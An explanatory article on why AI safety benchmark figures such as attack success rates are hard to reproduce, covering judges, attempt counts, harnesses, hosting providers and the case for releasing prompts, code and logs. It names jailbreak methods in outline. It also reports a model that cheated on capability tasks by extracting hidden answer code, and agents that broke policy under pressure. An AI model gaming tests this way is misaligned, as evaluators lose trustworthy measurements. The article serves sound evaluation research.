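# Reproducibility of AI safety benchmark results: publishing the method instead of the headline number

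## What a safety benchmark result is made of

An AI safety benchmark is a standard test of how often an AI system does something its developer wants to prevent, such as giving instructions for building a weapon or obeying commands an attacker has hidden in a web page. Model developers run these tests before a release, companies that sell protective filters run them to show customers that the filters work, and academic researchers run them to compare models and attacks. The public usually hears one headline number, such as "refuses 94% of harmful prompts" for a model or "blocks 95% of attacks" for a filter, and people quote and remember that number.

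A safety benchmark result is reproducible when someone other than its authors can obtain it again. Outsiders often cannot do this because they need the test prompts, the code and the scoring rules, which are often kept private. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice that the US standards agency issued in January 2026, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". Six months later NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, published a guide called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide does not cover the testing of safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop harmful output or actions, such as refusal training or a filter.

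### The five parts

A safety benchmark result comes from a corpus, a system under test, a harness, a judge and a counting rule. Changing any of them can change the figure.

The corpus is the set of test inputs. It contains attacks and, if the tester also wants to measure needless refusals, harmless requests. An attack combines a goal with a disguise. The goal might be to get instructions for a phishing website. The disguise might be adding a suffix that tells the model how to begin its answer, or encoding the request in Base64. Researchers call this kind of attack on a model's refusals a jailbreak. The same goal can be disguised in hundreds of ways, so "400 attacks" may mean 400 goals or a handful.

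The system under test includes the model, its configuration, and any filters and tools. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) writes a response as $R = L(P; \phi)$, where the system $L$ receives the prompt $P$ under the configuration $\phi$. The configuration includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing each word) and the limit on the answer's length. The host also matters. NAAIMES warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, and that outputs vary from run to run even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests.

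The harness is the code that feeds the corpus to the system, records the responses and computes the score. Much of this code is routine, but whoever writes it must decide how many times to retry a failed call, when to stop attacking a goal, and what to do with output the scoring code cannot read.

The judge, which can be a person, a rule or another language model, decides whether a response counts as a safety failure. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) includes two judges that define a successful attack very differently. One was a keyword rule that counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of a list of refusal phrases. The other was a language model that followed the written criteria of StrongREJECT, an earlier benchmark. Under the published criteria, a refusal scores zero, and any other answer is rated from 1 to 5 for specificity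 ($s$) and for convincingness ($c$), which combine into $(s + c - 2)/8$. Nguyen and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as a success. A rambling answer that contains no refusal phrase is therefore a success for the attacker under the keyword rule but scores close to zero under the StrongREJECT criteria. This disagreement comes from the definitions, but judges also make plain mistakes.

### Attack success rate

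The counting rule turns the judge's verdicts into a percentage. For attacks the usual percentage is the attack success rate (ASR), and its name misleads. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, an ASR is the share of attack *goals* that somebody achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. Nguyen and colleagues give a common version, which in slightly simplified form is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\,\text{for some } t \le K:\; J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\,\right]$$

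The goals are $q_1$ to $q_n$, $y_{it}$ is the response to attempt $t$ at goal $i$, and $J$ is the judge's verdict, which is 1 for a success. The tester allows up to $K$ attempts at each goal and counts the goal as achieved if any attempt succeeds. The result is the fraction of goals achieved.

The rate of harmful responses can differ greatly depending on whether it is counted by attempts or by goals. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of 100 goals, and the judge marks 40 of the 1,000 responses as harmful. The rate is 4% when counted by attempts, but when counted by goals it could be anywhere from 4%, if all the harmful responses belong to the same four goals, to 40%, if each belongs to a different goal.

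The rule that one success in $K$ attempts is enough goes by the name best-of-K. (Some authors say "Top-1", though they do not all mean the same thing by it.) Its effect is easy to work out if the attempts at a goal are independent and each succeeds with the same probability $p$. All $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so at least one succeeds with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with $p = 0.01$, the chance of success is 1% for a single attempt, about 60% for 90 attempts and about 98% for 400. The attack is no better on the 400th attempt than on the first. The calculation makes the strong assumption that attempts are independent. It therefore underestimates the success of an adaptive attacker, who revises each attempt in light of the last, and overestimates the success of repeating the same text to a system that always gives it the same answer.

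*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) proposes a rule at the opposite extreme from best-of-$k$, under which a jailbreak prompt counts as a success only if all $k$ independent evaluations return a harmful verdict. If each evaluation has a 50% chance of returning a harmful verdict, the prompt has a 99.9% chance of counting as a success under best-of-10 and a 0.1% chance under the all-of-ten rule. NAAIMES also mentions using a majority of the attempts or the mean across them, and advises evaluators to document whichever rule they pick, because the choice changes what the test measures.

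### Detection rate and false alarm rate

Different figures are usually reported for filters, which read a request or a response and either let it through or flag it. A filter's detection rate is the share of attacks that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags by mistake. Neither figure means much without the other, since a filter that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. Many filters compute a score and flag whatever exceeds a threshold, so the vendor can lower the threshold to detect more attacks, but this also produces more false alarms.

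Attack success rate (ASR) and detection rate sometimes describe the same test. *AttackEval* (2026), a study of prompt injection (attacks that hide instructions in a model's input), defines the ASR against a defence as the proportion of attack prompts that reach the model unfiltered, which is 100% minus the detection rate. But an attack that gets past the filter may still produce nothing harmful, because the model can refuse it. An ASR of 5% at the filter is therefore a different result from an ASR of 5% at the model's output, and a press release can include either figure without specifying where it was measured.

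### Repeating, reproducing, replicating, re-deriving

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results other people have checked, and conferences outside it have borrowed its definitions. The current version, 1.1, dates from August 2020. A researcher *repeats* a result by reliably obtaining it again with the same setup. According to ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), an independent group *reproduces* a result by obtaining it with the authors' own artefacts, and *replicates* it by obtaining it with artefacts that the group developed completely independently. Older papers may use these last two terms in the opposite senses, because the 2020 revision swapped them.

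An artefact is any digital object that the authors created for the study or that the experiment generated. A safety benchmark's artefacts are the corpus, the harness, the judge's instructions, the version identifiers and the logged responses.

A more modest check comes before any of these. To *re-derive* a number is to recompute it from the materials its authors released. Given a log of verdicts and the counting rule, this takes a spreadsheet and no queries to the model. The answer should match exactly, and if it does not, someone has made a mistake or counted in a way the paper does not describe. Reproduction requires a fresh run, and since model outputs vary, the new figure will rarely match the old one to the decimal. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) instead requires agreement within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, with differences too small to change the paper's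 main claims. Replication is the most demanding check, since a new team must use new prompts and new code to find out whether the result was a fact about the system or about one set of files.

### Two meanings of "publishing the method"

A vendor who says "we publish our methodology" may mean a prose description that states how many attacks were used, which categories they covered, and that a language model scored the results. A reader can learn what kind of test it was and criticise its design, but cannot run it. The vendor may also mean materials that a reader can run.

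*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, adopt levels of disclosure. The fullest level consists of the prompts, code, scoring rubrics, datasets or stand-ins for them, version identifiers, and instructions sufficient to reproduce the claim. At the level below, the public gets a summary of methods and results, and approved reviewers see the materials in private. The paper lists what someone needs to check a claim such as "our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts": the prompt set, the judge protocol, the version identifier and the scoring rubric. According to the paper, authors typically withhold the prompt set, omit the instructions to the raters and give no reason for the threshold.

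Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the jailbreak literature and found that definitions of attack success rate (ASR) are frequently ambiguous and that the accompanying code often omits the ASR computation. A reader of such a paper can run the released attack code and still not know how the percentage was calculated from the responses.

### An invented example

In a made-up example, a vendor tests a filter on 400 attacks and 1,000 harmless requests. The filter blocks 380 of the attacks and wrongly flags 30 of the harmless requests. The vendor announces that the filter "blocks 95% of attacks".

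The Wilson method gives the 95% block rate a 95% confidence interval of about 92.4% to 96.7%. This interval covers only sampling error, and it assumes that the 400 attacks are independent samples from a wider population of attacks. If they are instead 40 attacks, each worded in ten ways, and the filter always blocks either all the versions of an attack or none, then it has blocked 38 of 40 attacks and the interval widens to about 83.5% to 98.6%. The headline number is the same in both cases, so a reader needs the corpus to know which interval applies. Neither interval accounts for the possibility that the attacks were the wrong ones to test.

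Next, suppose the attacker can retry. If each attempt gets past the filter with probability 0.05, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The announced 95% is not enough to justify this calculation. If the filter is deterministic, 20 of the 400 attacks always pass and 380 never do, so resending the same text gains nothing and the best-of-10 rate stays at 5%. If instead half of the attacks never pass and the other half pass one time in ten, the best-of-10 rate is about 33%. Nguyen and colleagues note that applying the formula to an average probability does not usually give the average result. As long as the attempts are independent and the average stays at 5%, the best-of-10 rate can be at most about 40%, but an attacker who learns from each failure could exceed that.

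The false alarms matter most once the filter is in use. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are attacks, and the filter flags 95 of them. It also flags 3% of the 99,900 harmless requests, which is 2,997. So 95 of the 3,092 flagged requests are attacks, about 3%. A customer who read the vendor's accurate "95%" figure and expected most alarms to be real would be badly wrong.

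The record below is roughly the "minimum record for reproduction" that Nguyen and colleagues drew up for jailbreak studies, cut down to fit this case. A reader can recompute the 95% from the log and the counting rule alone, but needs nearly all of the record to reproduce the result.

- The log, with one row for each attempt at each of the 400 attacks and the filter's verdict in it, including the calls that failed and what the harness did about them.
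- The counting rule: how many attempts each attack had, when the harness stopped, and how the vendor averaged. If the filter blocked 297 of 300 attacks of one kind and 83 of 100 of another, the pooled rate is 95% but the average of the two categories is 91%.
- The 400 prompts themselves, with their sources, the rules by which the vendor selected them, and a note of which ones are variants of the same goal.
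- The grounds for calling each prompt an attack. In a test of a filter this labelling does much of the judge's work. If the vendor scored the model's final answers instead, the reader needs the judge's version, instructions and threshold.
- The exact version of the filter and its threshold, along with the model, system prompt and provider if the test ran through a complete product.
- The harness code, down to the specific revision, with its settings and random seeds.
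- The 1,000 harmless requests and the verdicts on them. The 95% can do without these, but the 3% false alarm rate cannot.

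## How unreported choices change the result

Changing any item in such a record can move the headline number, sometimes from one end of the scale to the other. People who want tests released and people who want them kept closed agree on this but disagree about the remedy. Much of the evidence comes from small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so a researcher can vary one choice at a time.

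### The judge

Nguyen and colleagues tried eight published jailbreaks on three such models, Llama 2-7B and Vicuna-7B from 2023 and the newer Qwen3-8B. They used 50 harmful requests from a public list called AdvBench, so each attack had 150 cases. They judged the answers with the keyword rule, the language model that follows the StrongREJECT criteria, and a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The percentages below are shares of the 150 cases that count as successes under each judge.

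| Attack | Keyword rule | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context attack | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
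| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The top three attacks under the keyword rule rank last, sixth and fifth under the StrongREJECT criteria. The reason is fairly clear for the low-resource-language attack, which puts requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's 50 final answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These answers contain neither a refusal phrase nor any help with the request.

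The judges differ in more than strictness. DeepInception never succeeds according to the classifier but succeeds in more than a third of cases under the StrongREJECT criteria. On Vicuna alone, the persuasion attack scores 92% under the keyword rule, 18% under the classifier and 100% under the StrongREJECT criteria. The 100% figure may be unreliable because Qwen3-30B, the model that applied the criteria, also wrote the persuasion prompts. The judges may also have scored different answers. When an attack produced several, the keyword rule needed only one without a refusal phrase, the classifier received one picked by a separate scorer, and the StrongREJECT judge took the highest-scoring one. The study shows that the choice of judge greatly affects the result, but it had no human labels to show which judge was right.

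*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated judges with human majority votes on 596 responses to requests from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark of harmful behaviours. A judge's precision is the share of the responses it flags that people also call harmful, and its recall is the share of the harmful responses that it flags. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general language models acting as judges had precisions between 0.81 and 0.94, but recalls between 0.06 and 0.65.

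These errors feed directly into the attack success rate. If a fraction $\pi$ of the responses is truly harmful, the judge correctly flags a fraction $\pi \times \text{recall}$, and those correct flags make up a fraction of all its flags equal to the precision. So

$$\text{reported rate} = \pi \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

If 40% of the responses were harmful and the judges had the precision and recall that Gao measured, the measured harmful rate would be about 47% with the classifier, about 30% with the language-model judge that has the best recall, and about 3% with the one that has the worst. The classifier would wrongly flag about 13% of harmless responses. With the same error rates on a model whose responses are harmful 2% of the time, the classifier would give a rate of 14.5%, nearly all of it false alarms. A judge can therefore be adequate for comparing strong attacks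 on weak models but useless for certifying that a model is safe.

The choice of judge can also change which model looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which it reversed the order of two Claude models. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, however, Vicuna looked the most vulnerable under all three judges.

### Outcomes that are neither success nor failure

Some runs end in ways the scoring rules don't cover, so how they count depends on a researcher's judgement or the code's default behaviour. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked Vicuna-7B with 100 harmful requests, both undefended and behind each of seven safeguards. Their judge, a language model with safety training, refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses. A second judge from another developer graded all 240 and classified 167 as successful attacks. Counting the refusals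 as failed attacks would have understated the attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for a typical safeguard. A harness that records a zero whenever it cannot read a verdict makes this mistake by default.

A much larger effect of the same kind appeared in a test of capability rather than safety. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of work for a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

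METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the runs with cheating gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because it leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting the cheating as success gives more than 270 hours. METR published all three estimates and considers none of them robust. It believes the harness's prompts and the exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a different harness might have produced a different spread.

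### The number of attempts

In their main comparison, Nguyen and colleagues allowed the attacks different numbers of attempts. DeepInception got one response per request, and rewriting got up to 25, in five separate chains of up to five revisions. On Vicuna, under the StrongREJECT criteria, DeepInception scored 32% and rewriting 64%. When the team gave DeepInception five responses and limited rewriting to a single chain of up to five revisions, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%.

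The original gap is probably not due to luck, despite the sample of only 50 requests, because the Wilson intervals for 32% and 64% (about 21% to 46% and 50% to 76%) do not overlap. A more serious limit is that the second experiment changed both the number of responses and the number of separate starting points for rewriting, so it does not show how much each contributed to the fall. The team also ran each version only once. Even so, a researcher comparing the attacks would have recommended rewriting under the first setup and DeepInception under the second.

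In a second follow-up, the team used no attack and sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 unchanged, 100 times each. The temperature was 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Llama 2 had scored 0% under every judge with a single response per request. With 100 responses, it scored 100% under the keyword rule, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the StrongREJECT criteria.

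The 100% means only that each request got at least one answer without a refusal phrase, and some of those answers were incoherent. One author read the answers and, using subjective criteria, put the true figure at roughly 42%. Repeating a request gives the model more chances to misbehave and the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly counts one harmless answer in 100 as a success, and its mistakes are independent, then 100 harmless answers to a request will produce at least one false success 63% of the time.

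If that reading is about right, the chance of a harmful answer on a single attempt was above zero, despite the score of 0%. If every request had the same chance of a harmful answer, a rate of 50% after 100 independent attempts would imply a chance of about 0.7% per attempt. A test that made 50 such requests once each would then produce a score of exactly 0% about seven times in ten.

### The settings of the attack

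Most attacks have adjustable settings, and papers often report the result for only one combination. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested 36 combinations of two settings for one published attack, running each on 100 HarmBench requests. On the open-weight model Mistral-7B, the best combination scored 81% and the average was about 16%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best scored 17% and the average was 2.7%.

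The same runs also give a third number, the share of the 100 requests that succeeded under at least one of the 36 combinations. This share was 100% for Mistral-7B and 43% for Llama-3.1-8B, and the Llama figure is two and a half times the best single score.

Maple and colleagues conclude that the best score overstates typical performance about fivefold on Mistral-7B, but that depends on what counts as typical. Fifteen of the 36 combinations never succeeded on that model, and adding more combinations that fail would lower the average further without making anybody safer. The best score, 81%, is the relevant figure for a defender who expects attackers to know the good settings. For a defender who expects them to try everything, the relevant figure is the combined share of 100%, which is in effect a best-of-36 result. The average mainly indicates how much a second team's figure might differ if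 the first team did not report its settings. The gap was smaller with another attack, PAIR. Across nine combinations on Mistral-7B, the best score was 69%, the average was about 40% and the combined share was 88%.

### The harness

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) examined the harness with six newer and larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4. The tests covered social bias, truthfulness, refusals, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that wrap a model in extra steps such as tool use or self-criticism. After exclusions, 60,112 scored responses remained.

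Two of the scaffolds changed the overall safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, map-reduce, lowered it from 75.9% to 68.6%. Map-reduce splits a task into parts, sends each part to the model separately and combines the answers. Gringras found that the separate calls nearly always left out the multiple-choice options, so the model answered open-ended questions and a later step converted its answers into choices. A reader who saw only the two scores might have concluded that splitting up tasks makes models less safe.

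A further experiment suggested how much question format alone can change scores. Gringras put the same questions to five models in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The share of non-sycophantic answers was 33.7% in multiple-choice form and 53.3% in open-ended form, and the unbiased share rose from 94.3% to 99.2%. GPT-5.2 ranked first for resisting sycophancy in multiple-choice form, and Opus 4.6 ranked first in open-ended form. Code extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the gaps reflect both the format and the scoring method and do not show that the models behaved better or worse.

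Averages over models can also hide opposite effects. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Scoring errors can also change the result. A faulty text-matching pattern produced a spurious 48-point gap on a control test of factual recall, which Gringras discovered by reading the responses alongside their scores. Replacing the language-model judge with a keyword rule for refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five exploratory findings. One limitation is that Opus 4.6 built most of the test pipeline and was also one of the models tested. Excluding it reduces the map-reduce drop from 7.3 points to 5.6. Gringras released the code so that others could repeat the tests with a pipeline built by a different model.

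Capability tests show effects of a similar size. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, reports in its post *Why benchmarking is hard* that switching the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, moves GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Simple tests seem less sensitive. Four popular code libraries run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, with different prompts and default temperatures. When Epoch AI varied these choices for one model, its scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that was not statistically significant because the test has so few questions. An undisclosed prompt or temperature is a reason to ask for more detail, but it may not have affected the result much.

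### The provider

Several companies may host the same open-weight model, and Epoch AI found that the choice of provider was the largest source of variation in its benchmark results. It ran GPQA-Diamond through many providers while keeping everything else constant. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports, based on Epoch's chart, that one model, GLM-4.6, scored around 80% with some providers and below 40% with others.

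Much of this has little to do with how well the model reasons. Some providers rejected requests for exceeding a rate limit, some returned empty or truncated answers, and some imposed a lower length limit than they advertised. For this experiment, Epoch AI retried failed calls up to three times and marked those that still failed as wrong answers. It does not normally apply this rule to the scores it publishes.

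In a safety test, the same faults could bias the result in either direction, depending on the scoring method. The keyword rule counts an empty answer as a successful attack, but a judge that looks for useful harmful content counts it as a failed one, which makes the model look safer than it is.

Hosts can also alter the system itself. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of hosted open-weight models, lists differences in safety wrappers, context windows (how much text the model can take in) and quantization (storing a model's weights at lower precision to save memory). If a host adds a filter, a benchmark run there measures the filter along with the model. Sometimes the responses come from a different model than the one the tester requested. Gringras had to throw out 2,000 sycophancy responses attributed to Gemini 3 Pro because Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them.

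### Random variation

A second run can differ from the first even when every choice is fixed. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices). A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different labels in different runs. At temperature zero, where a model should always pick its most probable next word, the labels for 5% to 12% of the requests still changed with the seed, partly because the judge labelled inconsistently. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable.

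When a quarter of the requests change label, the headline number moves by less than 25 percentage points, because many of the changes cancel out and some are only between refusal and partial help. Suppose that 10% of the 876 requests behave like coin tosses and the rest never change. The standard deviation of the overall rate from run to run is then about half a percentage point. With only 50 requests, it is about 2.2 points. Random variation of this kind most affects small tests, best-of-K results, and claims about *which* requests a model fails on.

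Alotaibi and Ahmed studied that last kind of claim. They ran the same automated attack three times against Vicuna with no safeguard in place, changing only the seed. Each run gives a list of 100 outcomes, one for each request. To compare two lists they used the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to yes-or-no data:

$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}\,n_{00} - n_{10}\,n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}$$

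Here $n_{11}$ is the number of requests on which both runs succeeded, $n_{00}$ is the number on which both failed, and $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ are the numbers on which only the first run and only the second run succeeded, respectively. The value is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they overlap no more than expected by chance.

The coefficients for the three pairs of runs were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620. The attack succeeded on 74% of requests overall. If two runs each succeed on 74 of 100 requests, a coefficient of 0.620 means they disagree on about 15 of them. Two teams could therefore publish the same headline number and have quite different lists of failures.

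Some of that disagreement might come from the judge, so the researchers also compared two sets of verdicts on identical responses. These agreed at 0.926 on average, which suggests that the attack's own randomness is the main cause. The 0.926 somewhat overstates the judge's consistency, since each verdict was a majority over several gradings. When the researchers repeated a single grading call word for word, the verdict changed 4.7% of the time. The model's text was a third, smaller source of variation. In a re-run with the same prompts and no deliberate randomness, 6.3% of 700 responses came out different. When two candidate next words are almost tied, tiny rounding differences from how requests are batched can change which one the model picks.

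Alotaibi and Ahmed examined whether different safeguards fail on the same requests, which would make stacking them less useful. For pairs that didn't include the one safeguard that blocked nearly everything, the coefficients ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Repeat runs of the attack with no safeguard agreed with each other at about the same level. Without those runs, Alotaibi and Ahmed could easily have mistaken the coefficients for strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

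### One name, two tests

The name of a benchmark may not identify the test that was run. In the original HarmBench, testers apply 16 attack methods to each harmful request, and a classifier built on Llama-2-13B judges the responses. HELM Safety, a leaderboard run by a Stanford research centre, also reports HarmBench scores. According to AIMS's *HarmBench*, a page in a Stanford catalogue of benchmark data, HELM sends each request to the model directly and uses its own safety classifier. A "HarmBench score" can therefore measure how a model responds to plain harmful requests or to attacks meant to get past its safeguards.

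Alotaibi and Ahmed's results for undefended Vicuna suggest how much the attack success rate can depend on the attack method, although their 100 requests come from a different benchmark. The rate was 7% when they sent the requests plainly, 32% when they appended the same text to every request, and 74% when an automated search tailored a prompt to each one.

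## The case for releasing the test prompts and the code

The choice of judge or hosting company can change a result by tens of percentage points, and a reader who sees only the headline number cannot tell which choices produced it. Supporters of open release therefore argue that developers should publish the test prompts and code, so that anyone who doubts the number can change one choice and see how the result changes. Some also make a political argument. *Reproducibility* (2025) contends that AI research is published so quickly, and with such weak reproducibility standards, that policymakers struggle to separate sound findings from noise. It argues that this favours regulatory capture, in which companies steer the rules that govern them.

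### Why a description of the method falls short

Published descriptions often lack the detail needed to check a claim. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined whether a reader could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, using only the information released with each claim. Only 21% passed. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, an incomplete account of the protocol, and no access to the context of the test. Chaudhury designed the rubric for this audit, and the sample is small, so 21% is a rough figure.

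Authors who publish their methods in good faith leave things out too. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes eight months of running Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests that volunteers rebuild from published papers. The volunteers compare each rebuilt test's scores with the original scores and investigate any gap of more than 5%. Such gaps are fairly common, because papers omit details such as the temperature or the exact endpoint used to reach the model.

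A longer description would only partly solve this, because authors can describe only the choices they know they made. For example, the map-reduce scaffold dropped the multiple-choice options from nearly all its calls. Before Gringras noticed the problem, a careful methods section would have accurately described the scaffold as splitting each task into parts, but it would not have mentioned the missing options.

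### What each artefact lets a critic do

Publishing the corpus lets critics look for mislabelled items. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks in the airline part of τ-Bench, a public test in which an AI agent handles requests from a simulated traveller. In nine, the official answer contradicted the policy the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and another eight had database or grading errors.

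The benchmark's usual score counts a task only if the agent succeeds on every attempt, and here each agent had five attempts per task. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. The search began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so it was more likely to find errors that lower scores than errors that raise them, and 40% may be too high. Still, Kirgis and colleagues later learned that another team had already found many of the same errors. The same kind of mistake in a safety test could make a good filter look bad, since the filter would lose a point for correctly letting through a harmless request labelled as an attack.

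Publishing the harness lets critics find bugs in it. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites two published scores for LLaMA 65B on the general-knowledge test MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8, and the difference came from the harness. Abbas and colleagues list buggy code from the original authors among the main barriers to rebuilding tests, and outsiders can fix that code only if it is public.

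Critics can also use the released code and prompts to try stronger attacks. Suppose a vendor's filter blocks 95% of a fixed set of prompts. A researcher with the vendor's materials can keep the same goals, judge and counting rule, and change only the prompts, revising them based on what the filter blocks. If the block rate falls to 60%, the new attacks are the likely cause. A researcher who built the test from scratch might also get 60%, but the vendor could blame the difference on the researcher's scoring.

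A critic who has the judge's instructions and threshold can measure the judge's errors, as Gao did, and estimate how much they distort the headline number.

Version identifiers help a critic tell a failed reproduction from a test of a different system, but they are often missing, as are the settings. Batzner and colleagues built a shared format and public database for evaluation results, which held more than 200,000 results by May 2026. The hosting platform was missing or marked unknown in 98% of the rows. Temperature was reported in only 23% of rows on average, with each of the 31 reporting formats weighted equally. Much of the data comes from papers and leaderboards, so some of the original testers may have kept settings that never reached the database.

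Finally, logged responses let a critic score the same answers again with another judge, or read them. Suppose, in an invented case, that a vendor makes one attempt at each of 1,000 goals and its judge flags 50 responses as harmful, for an attack success rate of 5%. A critic reads those 50 and agrees about 40. The critic then reads a random 200 of the other 950 and finds four harmful responses that the judge missed. The corrected estimate is

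$$\frac{40 + 950 \times \frac{4}{200}}{1000} = 5.9\%$$

The 95% Wilson interval for 4 out of 200 is about 0.8% to 5.0%, so the corrected rate is between about 4.7% and 8.8%. The critic has checked the judge by reading 250 responses, without querying the model.

### Why logs often matter more than code

By the time a critic runs the code to check a disputed result, the developer may have updated or withdrawn the model. As Qin and Tong (2026) argue in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, a new run answers a new question and cannot reconstruct the original event.

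Qin and Tong tried to reconstruct past claims for 124 tests in a fixed snapshot of Inspect Evals. Enough evidence survived for only 14. The other 110 often had working code but lacked the old observations or the judge's decisions. In their main review, Qin and Tong classified the reasons for 103 of these failures. In 47 cases nothing tied the surviving evidence to the claim, in 35 the results needed for a comparison were missing, and in nine the judge's records were missing. Inspect Evals is for running tests, not archiving old results, and many of its tests measure capability. The count therefore shows how little evidence can accompany runnable code, not how many safety claims are wrong.

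Where the outcomes do survive, a critic can find out which conclusions depend on the scoring rule. Let $D$ be the preserved evidence, $f$ a scoring rule, $V(f;D)$ the scores it gives, and $q$ a question such as "which model is safest?". For a set $\mathcal{F}$ of defensible rules, the possible answers are

$$\mathcal{I}_q(D,\mathcal{F}) = \{\,q(V(f;D)) : f \in \mathcal{F}\,\}$$

If this set has one member, the answer is the same whichever rule the critic picks. Qin and Tong applied this to AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on AI agents. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, under each of five rules applied to the same attack outcomes.

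| Scoring rule | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 2.0 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, as published | 1.1 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| Pooled over all runs | 1.1 | 14.1 | 27.2 |
| Average over common task suites | 1.5 | 26.7 | 30.7 |
| Conditional on utility | 1.3 | 32.0 | 19.7 |
| Worst task suite | 3.8 | 66.7 | 57.1 |

Qin and Tong accept the first two rules for their main analysis and treat the other three as plausible but disputed. Claude has the lowest rate under all five. Gemini does better than GPT-4o-mini under three rules and worse under the other two, so a customer choosing between those two models would need to know which rule fits the intended use. Readers could not have worked out these results from the published figures alone.

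Logs of agent runs also record behaviour that a pass-or-fail verdict leaves out. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 τ-Bench tasks in which the simulated traveller pushes the agent to break company policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to break policy. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release logs by default, including the grader's input, rubric and decision. To address concerns about contamination, trade secrets and privacy, they suggest removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access.

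They also answer the objection that long logs need language models to read them, which brings back the problem of unreliable judges. They argue that spotting a particular behaviour in a transcript is much easier than performing the task. This is convincing for conspicuous actions such as deleting a database, but less so for deciding whether an answer is harmful, since the general language models that Gao tested as judges missed many harmful responses.

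Logs cover only the attacks that someone tried, and the developer decides which logs to release. A developer could run a test five times and publish only the log of the best run. Critics therefore still need the test prompts and the code so that they can rerun the test or try a stronger attack.

### Open practice

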